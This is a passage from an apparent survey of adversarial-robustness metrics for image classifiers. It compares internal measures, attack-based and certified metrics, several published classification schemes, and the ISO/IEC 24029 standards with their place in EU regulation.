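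A correlation can also disappear when the set of models grows. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) measured roughly the width of the zone around the decision boundary where a model's prediction is uncertain. This width distinguished the more robust models in the paper from the less robust ones, while the average margin did not. The minimum margin was almost zero for every model because some images lay very close to the boundary.

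Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested boundary thickness and many other measures on 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They varied eight training choices, including architecture, training method and batch size, and attacked each network with ten steps of PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Overall, boundary thickness had a rank correlation of −0.02 with their target, but the correlation was strong among networks with ordinary adversarial training.

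However, their target was the robust generalisation gap, not robust accuracy. The gap is accuracy under attack on the training images minus accuracy under attack on the test images. A network that misclassifies every attacked image has a gap of zero, and so does one that classifies them all correctly, so a measure that predicts the gap may not identify the more robust model.

Surprisingly, networks with steeper gradients tended to have smaller gaps between their robustness on training and test images. The gap had a correlation of −0.23 with the local Lipschitz constant and −0.42 with the norm of the input gradient. This is probably due in part to undefended networks, which have steep gradients and no robustness to lose on test images. But that can't be the full explanation, because the gradient norm still predicted the gap within a single training method and among networks with similar average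 loss.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the correlations held when only one training choice changed, which is closer to comparing models of similar strength. The correlations varied a lot, and no measure was reliable throughout. When only the batch size changed, the gradient norm's average correlation was −0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.45, so in some groups of networks the relationship was absent or reversed. The standard deviations were even larger for choices with two options, but these mean less because each correlation comes from a single pair of networks and can only be 1 or −1.

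Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained many versions of three small CIFAR-10 architectures and compared internal measures with the drop in accuracy from the training images to corrupted or perturbed test images. When two networks differed only in learning rate, many measures predicted which had the larger drop with close to chance accuracy. These measures did better when the networks differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

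They also used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 sets, and recorded the regret, which is how much worse the chosen network was than the best one in the set. Regret is 0 if the chosen network was the best in the set and 1 if it was the worst.

| Method of choosing | Average regret | Choice in the best 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest input gradient norm | 0.135 | 65% |
| Lowest sharpness | 0.144 | 62% |
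| Highest accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 58% |
| Random | 0.394 | 20% |

Sharpness measures how much the loss rises when the network's weights change slightly. Both internal measures did much better than chance but only a little better than clean accuracy, and the confidence intervals overlap. Nakai and colleagues call the ranking exploratory, partly because they did not set the cut-off for including networks in advance. As with Kim and colleagues, the target is a gap, so a network with low accuracy everywhere can do well.

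A small gradient norm went with a small gap under corruption in one study but a large gap under attack in the other. The studies used different networks and training methods, so these results don't contradict each other. They do mean that the same internal property can be a good sign on one test and a bad sign on another.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, did use accuracy under attack as the target. They ran AutoAttack on 118 ImageNet models at L∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, which are small enough to leave a wide spread of accuracies. They compared the results with 106 benchmarks of how closely a model resembles biological vision. Some of the benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from primate brains, while others use only the model's answers.

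The average score on the brain-recording benchmarks explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. The average on a group of ordinary vision tasks, such as recognising images with reduced contrast, explained up to 27%, though the relationship was not statistically significant at the largest attack budget. Some individual benchmarks explained more, particularly ones about texture and shape. About five of the 106 benchmarks would be expected to pass a 5% significance test by chance, so these individual results need checking on other models, but their common theme is some evidence that they are real.

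Training a network to have a good internal property doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) limited how fast networks' outputs could change with their inputs and tried several kinds of final layer. With the usual softmax layer, the limit gave almost no benefit except on handwritten digits. On a small subset of ImageNet, the best final layer also depended on the attack. One did best under PGD, and another did best under the weaker one-step attack at all but the smallest budgets.

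These studies support using an internal measure to screen many similar networks, after checking on some of them that the measure works, but they don't support relying on one alone to choose between two strong models.

### White-box and black-box metrics compared

The best argument for white-box metrics is that they need not depend on an attack. Croce and Hein showed with AutoAttack how often evaluators had relied on attacks that were too weak. But gradient masking, a common reason attacks are weak, also distorts CLEVER and other metrics that use gradients. And researchers usually judge a new white-box metric by how well it agrees with attack results, which makes it hard to show that the metric is right when they differ. Certificates avoid both problems because a proof supports them.

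The best argument for black-box metrics is that they count the errors people care about. An adversarial accuracy of 50% has a clear meaning for any architecture, while an RDI of 0.41 has none without a comparison. But the accuracy figure applies only to one norm, one budget, one attack and one set of inputs. Plotting accuracy across budgets removes the dependence on a single budget, and using several attacks reduces the dependence on any one attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* found that accuracy under a one-step attack and accuracy under AutoAttack were correlated among models that did not mask their gradients, so a large difference between the two is a useful warning of masking.

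Black-box metrics also have the advantage of erring in a known direction. On a given test set, a weak attack can only make a model look more robust than it is, so evaluators can combine several attacks by keeping the worst result for each input. Certificates can only make a model look less robust than it is. Most other white-box scores can err either way, so evaluators can't combine two conflicting scores into a better one in this way. Even so, knowing the direction of error doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

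Both kinds of metric usually depend on the test set. CLEVER, Fisher scores and RDI all use particular inputs, even though they describe the model. A global Lipschitz constant does not, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that tight values are difficult to compute for deep networks, so most work relies on bounds and approximations. Changing the inputs can have a large effect. In one comparison in *GREAT Score*, AutoAttack's rankings on artificially generated images and on the ordinary test images had a correlation of only 0.6.

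Neither family clearly needs less computation. RDI is much faster than an attack, but *Complexity Matters* (2024) describes local Lipschitz constants as often intractable and their estimators as computationally demanding for large models. Su and colleagues computed CLEVER for only 100 of their 1,000 images because of the computation required. At its original settings, CLEVER needs about a million passes through the network for one image and one wrong label. AutoAttack needs a few thousand per image, and in tests by Scionis and colleagues it used fewer than 200 on networks with no robustness, because it can stop once an attack succeeds. Attacks still require a lot of computation on a large scale, and Kim and colleagues chose ten-step PGD over AutoAttack partly to reduce it.

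Black-box metrics in principle need much less access to the model, but a good estimate of adversarial accuracy often needs the model's gradients as well as its outputs. On the ImageNet networks of Guo and colleagues, an attack that used only the model's outputs left ALP with 21.6% accuracy and PAT with 14.8%. AutoAttack, which also uses gradients, left them with 0.0% and 0.2%. Judged by the first attack alone, ALP would have seemed clearly better than PAT. Gradients can also be unusable when they are available. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out seven networks with a built-in imitation of the visual cortex because AutoAttack would not run on them. They suspect that earlier results had overestimated the robustness of these networks, but the failed runs neither support nor contradict this.

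White-box metrics seem better suited to explaining a failure. Neuron sensitivity, for example, can indicate which layer amplifies a perturbation, and Guo and colleagues recommend it to people who want to change a network's structure. But the sensitivity of individual neurons depends on the scale of their outputs, so a large value doesn't prove that the layer caused the failure. Changing the layer and attacking the network again would be a more convincing test.

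Black-box results can also reveal more than a single average does. *GF-Score* (2026) breaks the GREAT Score down by class for 17 CIFAR-10 models and finds large differences between classes that the overall score hides. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, removes detail at different scales, from fine to coarse, to find which scales a model relies on when it processes images. A summary score based on this method correlates with errors under corruption and under two gradient attacks. Both methods can help an evaluator decide which inputs to examine next, though neither identifies the part of the network that causes an error.

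## Other ways of classifying the metrics

McCoppin and colleagues define their first two families by the information a metric uses, either properties of the model or only its outputs on test data. They define the other two by the kind of value a metric produces, either a distance or a combination of accuracy and distance. Because the scheme uses both criteria, some metrics belong to two families.

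### Hard cases for the four families

McCoppin and colleagues classify SPADE as model-based although it does not need the model's internals. Randomised smoothing is another exception, though they do not identify it as one. Their description of certificates cites work on smoothed classifiers, and a smoothing certificate needs only the labels that a model gives to noisy copies of an input.

CLEVER uses gradients, so it counts as model-based, but its score is a distance in the same units as the metrics in the third family. Certified accuracy fits both of the first two families.

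McCoppin and colleagues classify the accuracy-perturbation curve as test-data-based and the areas under it as hybrid. But the area under the whole curve equals the mean distance to the nearest error, which is their main example of a distance-based metric. For classifier A, the same value, 0.44, could therefore belong to any of the three families.

Two other entries in the test-data-based family do not meet its definition. The accuracy-robustness Pareto frontier can use any robustness metric, and Su and colleagues plotted theirs with CLEVER scores as well as attack distances. SCORE depends on the true label probabilities of perturbed inputs, and no test set contains those probabilities.

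A grid that keeps the two questions apart handles most of these cases better.

| What the metric reports | Final step needs the model's internals | Final step needs only outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Slope or other property | Fisher norm, neuron sensitivity | SPADE |
| Distance | CLEVER, certified radius from interval bounds | Mean attack distance, certified radius from smoothing |
| Share of correct labels | Certified accuracy from interval bounds | Adversarial accuracy, certified accuracy from smoothing |
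| Combination over many budgets | Area under a curve of certified accuracy from interval bounds | ARA, EVP |

Certified accuracy appears in both columns because the access it requires depends on the verification method. Someone who cannot see a model's weights can use smoothing but not interval bounds.

The grid has weaknesses too. For adversarial perturbations, the metrics in the last three rows mostly summarise the same list of distances, so the distinctions between those rows matter less than they seem to. The grid also puts an attack distance and a smoothing radius in the same cell, although the attack distance is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error and the smoothing radius is a lower bound.

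### Local and global metrics, and kinds of bound

In their survey, Wang and colleagues divide metrics into local ones, which describe the model around one input, and global ones, which describe it as a whole. They then divide the local metrics into exact, lower, upper and probabilistic bounds.

CLEVER is also hard to classify under this scheme. Wang and colleagues list it among the methods that compute lower bounds, and they define a lower bound as a size below which no perturbation changes the label. But CLEVER scores are sometimes larger than the size of a perturbation that an attack has already found to change the label. The scheme needs another category for estimates that can be too high or too low.

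A probabilistic bound describes a region in which at least a stated share of inputs keep their label, and it does not bound the distance to the nearest error. For example, the nearest error to the point (0.2, 0.3) is 0.2 away, but 99% of the disc of radius 0.21 around that point keeps A's label, as does 90% of the disc of radius 0.29. Wang and colleagues regard these larger regions as an advantage when the perturbations are not adversarial.

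They also acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of global robustness. Their table has two kinds of global metric: statistics of the local distances and correctness on a benchmark. Both depend on a particular set of test inputs, so neither covers the whole input space.

Stricter definitions cover it, but they have their own problems. Katz and colleagues' definition limits how much the outputs may differ between any two inputs within a given distance. For points 0.1 apart, model A's score can differ by 0.5 and model B's by 0.1, so B ranks as more robust. Multiplying B's scores by 10 raises its difference to 1, and A then ranks as more robust, although no label changes.

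A definition based on labels avoids that problem but has another. Any classifier that uses more than one label has inputs arbitrarily close to its decision boundary, so it cannot be robust everywhere. Leino and colleagues solve this by letting the classifier refuse to answer. If A refuses to label points within 0.125 of its boundary, no two points up to 0.25 apart can get opposite labels. A would then refuse to label only one of the five test points, (−0.1, 0.3), which is the one it gets wrong. B would still label all five under the same rule.

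### What a definition depends on

Tibo and colleagues separate robustness measures from the tools that estimate them. They require a measure to have a mathematical definition that does not involve any algorithm. Attack success rates and CLEVER scores count as tools because their values depend on how well a search or sampling procedure works. This explains why CLEVER and an attack can belong to different families and still estimate the same distance.

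They then sort the measures into three types. A type 1 measure depends only on the classifier, a type 2 measure also depends on the distribution of inputs, and a type 3 measure depends on the true labels as well. The next table shows one measure of each type for A and B, based on the average distance to a change of label. The values are for the case where u and v both range from −1 to 1 and the true label is +1 when v is positive and −1 when v is negative.

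| Type | How the average is taken | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over the whole square | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Over the five test points | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Over the test points, allowing only perturbations that keep the true label | 0.46 | No change of label at any distance |

The two classifiers tie on the first measure, A does better on the second, and B does better on the third. The type 1 result does not account for where the data lie, so it is a poor guide for anyone who knows what inputs to expect. The type 3 result requires labels for perturbed inputs, and those labels are rarely available.

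The framework also connects noise with attacks. Let Q be a distribution of perturbed inputs x′ around x. The basic measure is

ρ_Q(x) = the probability under Q that f(x′) = f(x).

Tibo and colleagues measure robustness to noise by averaging this probability over the inputs, and robustness to attack by counting only the inputs where the probability is exactly 1. With uniform noise in the disc of radius 0.21 around (0.2, 0.3), A therefore scores 0.99 for robustness to noise and 0 for robustness to attack.

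The main cost of this scheme is that it excludes most of the metrics people use. Tibo and colleagues treat robustness as separate from accuracy, so a metric that counts correct labels, such as adversarial accuracy or EVP, is not a pure robustness measure. They do show how to put the two back together. If a model has accuracy a, its label changes under a share d of perturbations, and the true label changes under a share t, then

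accuracy on perturbed data ≥ a − d − t.

In the earlier example with a noise level of 0.2, and assuming that noise never changes the true label, this guarantees A an accuracy of at least 80% − 9.8% = 70.2%. A's actual accuracy is 82.5%, because noise corrects some of its mistakes. B's guaranteed accuracy of 93.3% equals its actual accuracy, because B has no mistakes to correct.

### Judging the test data as well as the model

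Guo and colleagues divide their metrics (23 by their count, though their table has 24 rows) into data-oriented and model-oriented ones. The six data-oriented metrics evaluate the test inputs. Three measure how much of the network's range of internal activity the inputs reach, and three measure how visible the perturbations are. "Data-oriented" therefore does not mean the same as "test-data-based".

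Neuron boundary coverage is an example of the first kind. The training data establish a normal range for each neuron's output, leaving one region above the range and one below it. The metric is the share of these outer regions that the test inputs reach. None of the four families includes a metric like this, which is useful because a narrow test set can make any model look robust.

However, coverage depends on the model as well as the data. Inputs perturbed by an L∞ attack covered 27.8% of the boundary regions in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network but 6.2% in one trained with AWP. Guo and colleagues interpret high boundary coverage as a sign that the model receives many unexpected inputs and performs badly on them. A high value could therefore mean that the test set is thorough or that the model handles unexpected inputs poorly.

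One of the visibility metrics is even harder to classify. In the L2 norm, it has the same formula as the average relative distance that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used to measure a model's robustness. It can measure either visibility or robustness, depending on the attack. With a fixed-budget attack, the result mostly reflects the budget. For example, it was 1.9% for all five CIFAR-10 networks under an L2 attack. With a minimum-norm attack, the result reflects how far each network's errors are from the inputs.

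The model-oriented metrics measure either a model's behaviour or its structure. The behavioural metrics include accuracy under attack and corruption, and comparisons between a model's defended and undefended versions, such as the share of clean inputs that only the defended version classifies correctly. These comparisons measure a defence's side effects and involve no perturbation, so they do not fit the four-family scheme.

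The name "structure" evidently refers to what the metrics in this group describe rather than the access they need. The group contains neuron sensitivity, but also empirical boundary distance, which requires only the model's labels, and empirical noise insensitivity, which divides the change in a model's loss by the size of the change to its input. Like SPADE, empirical noise insensitivity estimates a slope without using the model's internals.

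Adversarial accuracy has two entries, one for white-box and one for black-box attacks. The white-box formula counts errors. That seems to be a slip, because the results table gives the undefended CIFAR-10 network 0.0% under AutoAttack. If that figure counted errors, it would mean the attack never succeeded.

Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, use the terms "data-centric" and "network-centric". They credit Guo and colleagues, and their table repeats 20 of the 24 entries under nearly the same headings. The table omits CLEVER and interval bounds, which they discuss in the text and which would have tested the scheme better than the metrics already in it.

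The fooling rate is the number of correct predictions on clean images divided by the number on perturbed images, and the retention rate is its reciprocal. At a perturbation budget of 0.25, model A has a fooling rate of 1.33 and a retention rate of 75%. The retention rate is easier to use because the fooling rate is undefined when a model gets no perturbed images right. This happens to model B at a budget of 0.35, where its retention rate is zero.

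### The kind of change to the input

Another approach sorts metrics by how the input changes. In *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022) wrote that robustness metrics lacked "a proper taxonomy". They distinguish distribution shifts, adversarial examples and other perturbations such as random noise. Effective robustness belongs to the first group, and adversarial accuracy, frequency and severity belong to the second.

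The metric given for the third group is the absolute difference between a model's loss with and without noise. Taking the absolute value is a mistake if the aim is to measure harm. With a noise level of 0.2, A's error rate falls from 20% to 17.5%, but the metric would be 2.5 points, the same as if the noise had raised the error rate by that amount.

DIN SPEC 92001-2, a German specification from 2020, similarly distinguishes adversarial robustness from corruption robustness. According to Wang and colleagues, it treats the first as a security concern and the second as a safety concern.

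This principle is a better guide than the four families to which metrics will agree. Scionis and colleagues found that changing the norm altered the rankings far more than changing from accuracy to distance did. Making full use of this would require subdividing the adversarial group by norm.

Researchers disagree about how separate the groups are. Karl and colleagues cite Laugros and colleagues, who found that robustness to common perturbations and robustness to attacks are independent. They also cite Gilmer and colleagues, who argue that both kinds of vulnerability are symptoms of one underlying problem. The second view is clearly right for a linear classifier, because the distance to the boundary determines the error rate under noise. But Taori and colleagues found no correlation between adversarial robustness and effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which suggests that at least newly collected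 photographs need their own group.

### Statistical, formal and empirical methods in ISO/IEC 24029

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC classify robustness assessments mainly by method. Part 1 of their 24029 series (ISO/IEC, 2021) is an overview of statistical methods, which calculate results from data; formal methods, which prove properties; and empirical methods, which rely on trials and expert judgement.

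The statistical metrics in part 1, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, are ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. They measure robustness only when an evaluator compares their values on normal and changed inputs, and the result then depends heavily on which measure is used. For example, under the strongest attack with a budget of 0.25, A's recall for the label +1 falls from 67% to 33%, but its precision stays at 100% because its remaining +1 labels are all correct.

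Part 2, ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal methods and four properties that they can check. Stability means that the output stays the same under a given change, which a certificate can prove. Sensitivity is how far the output moves, which a Lipschitz constant describes. Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the output, and whether a person finds that influence acceptable. Reachability concerns whether an agent controlled by a network can get into certain states, such as a collision. None of the four families of metrics covers reachability, because their metrics treat each input separately. A formal check can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion, and ISO/IEC intends such checks to complement statistical tests.

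Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* covers statistical methods. The December 2025 draft, released for comment in early 2026, describes five kinds of measure, though the final text may differ.

| Kind of measure | What the evaluator calculates | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The fall in accuracy or another score between expected and unexpected conditions | Pass or fail |
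| Targeted test | The share of test cases in which a known change causes a wrong response | Pass or fail |
| Separability metric | An estimated lower bound on the distance to a change of decision | Comparing models |
| Statistical reliability engineering | The probability that a perturbation violates a robustness property | Pass or fail |
| Curvature analysis | How curved the model's output space is | Comparing models |

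The example of a separability metric estimates a local Lipschitz constant with extreme value theory, as CLEVER does. It is classed as a statistical method, whereas Wang and colleagues class the closely related CLEVER as formal verification. The statistical label fits better, because the result is an estimate from a sample, not a proof. Randomised smoothing is harder to classify, because it uses a sample to establish a proof that holds with a stated confidence.

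ISO/IEC advises evaluators to use the separability and curvature methods only to compare models, not to assess them in absolute terms. None of the other schemes makes this useful distinction. But a metric with unreliable absolute values can also give unreliable comparisons. For example, gradient masking could raise one model's CLEVER score far above its true distance and leave another's unaffected.

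For the pass-or-fail measures, the organisation sets a threshold before the assessment. Evaluators need a minimum level of performance as well as a threshold for the performance drop, because the classifier that labels everything +1 keeps its 60% accuracy under any perturbation and so passes at any drop threshold.

The draft lists entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model's predicted probabilities are, under reliability engineering and associates low entropy with greater robustness. This is the most doubtful advice. If B is a logistic model, its average entropy is 0.98 bits, and multiplying its scores by 10 reduces this to 0.28 bits without moving the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues even cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which more uncertain predictions went with greater adversarial robustness.

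The draft also divides robustness by whether the changed inputs belong to the system's intended domain. For a system designed to recognise the German spoken in Germany, background noise is an in-domain problem and Austrian German is an out-of-domain one. The same recording could therefore be in-domain for one system and out-of-domain for another. ISO/IEC counts adversarial robustness as in-domain.

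A change in the mix of inputs can count as out-of-domain even if every individual input is normal. Model A, for example, is right on two thirds of the points labelled +1 and all of those labelled −1. If the share of +1 points rose from 60% to 80%, its expected accuracy would fall from 80% to 73%. A metric based on distance would not detect this change, because no input has been perturbed.

### The standards in European regulation

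The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted part 1 in December 2023. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only if the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so adoption by CEN and CENELEC is not enough.

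Part 1 could not serve this purpose because it is a technical report that surveys methods and sets no requirements. It gives companies and regulators background and a shared vocabulary. The draft of part 3 does contain requirements, but they mostly cover what an organisation must define, justify and document. The organisation still chooses the metric and the threshold, so two companies could both follow the text and accept very different levels of robustness.

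### Nine metrics in six schemes

The table classifies nine metrics under each scheme. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from the scheme's definitions, and "none" means the scheme has no suitable category. "Behaviour" and "structure" are the two groups of model-oriented metrics. Certified accuracy here comes from a formal verifier, not from smoothing. Most entries in the ISO/IEC column are statistical, because that category covers nearly anything an evaluator calculates from test data.

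| Metric | McCoppin and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Tibo and colleagues | Karl and colleagues | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | Model-based | Structure* | Local, lower bound | Tool | Adversarial* | Statistical* |
| SPADE | Model-based | Structure* | None* | None* | Adversarial* | Statistical* |
| Neuron sensitivity | Model-based* | Structure | None* | None* | Adversarial* | Statistical* |
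| Certified accuracy | Model-based and test-data-based* | Behaviour* | Global, from lower bounds* | None* | Adversarial* | Formal* |
| Adversarial accuracy | Test-data-based | Behaviour | Global, from upper bounds* | None*, but attack success rate is a tool | Adversarial | Statistical |
| Mean corruption error | Test-data-based* | Behaviour | Global, benchmark | None* | Other perturbations* | Statistical* |
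| Mean attack distance | Distance-based | Structure* | Global, from upper bounds | Tool for a type 2 measure* | Adversarial* | Statistical* |
| EVP under attack | Hybrid | Behaviour* | Global, from upper bounds* | None* | Adversarial* | Statistical* |
| Neuron boundary coverage | None* | Data-oriented | Test adequacy | None* | None* | None* |
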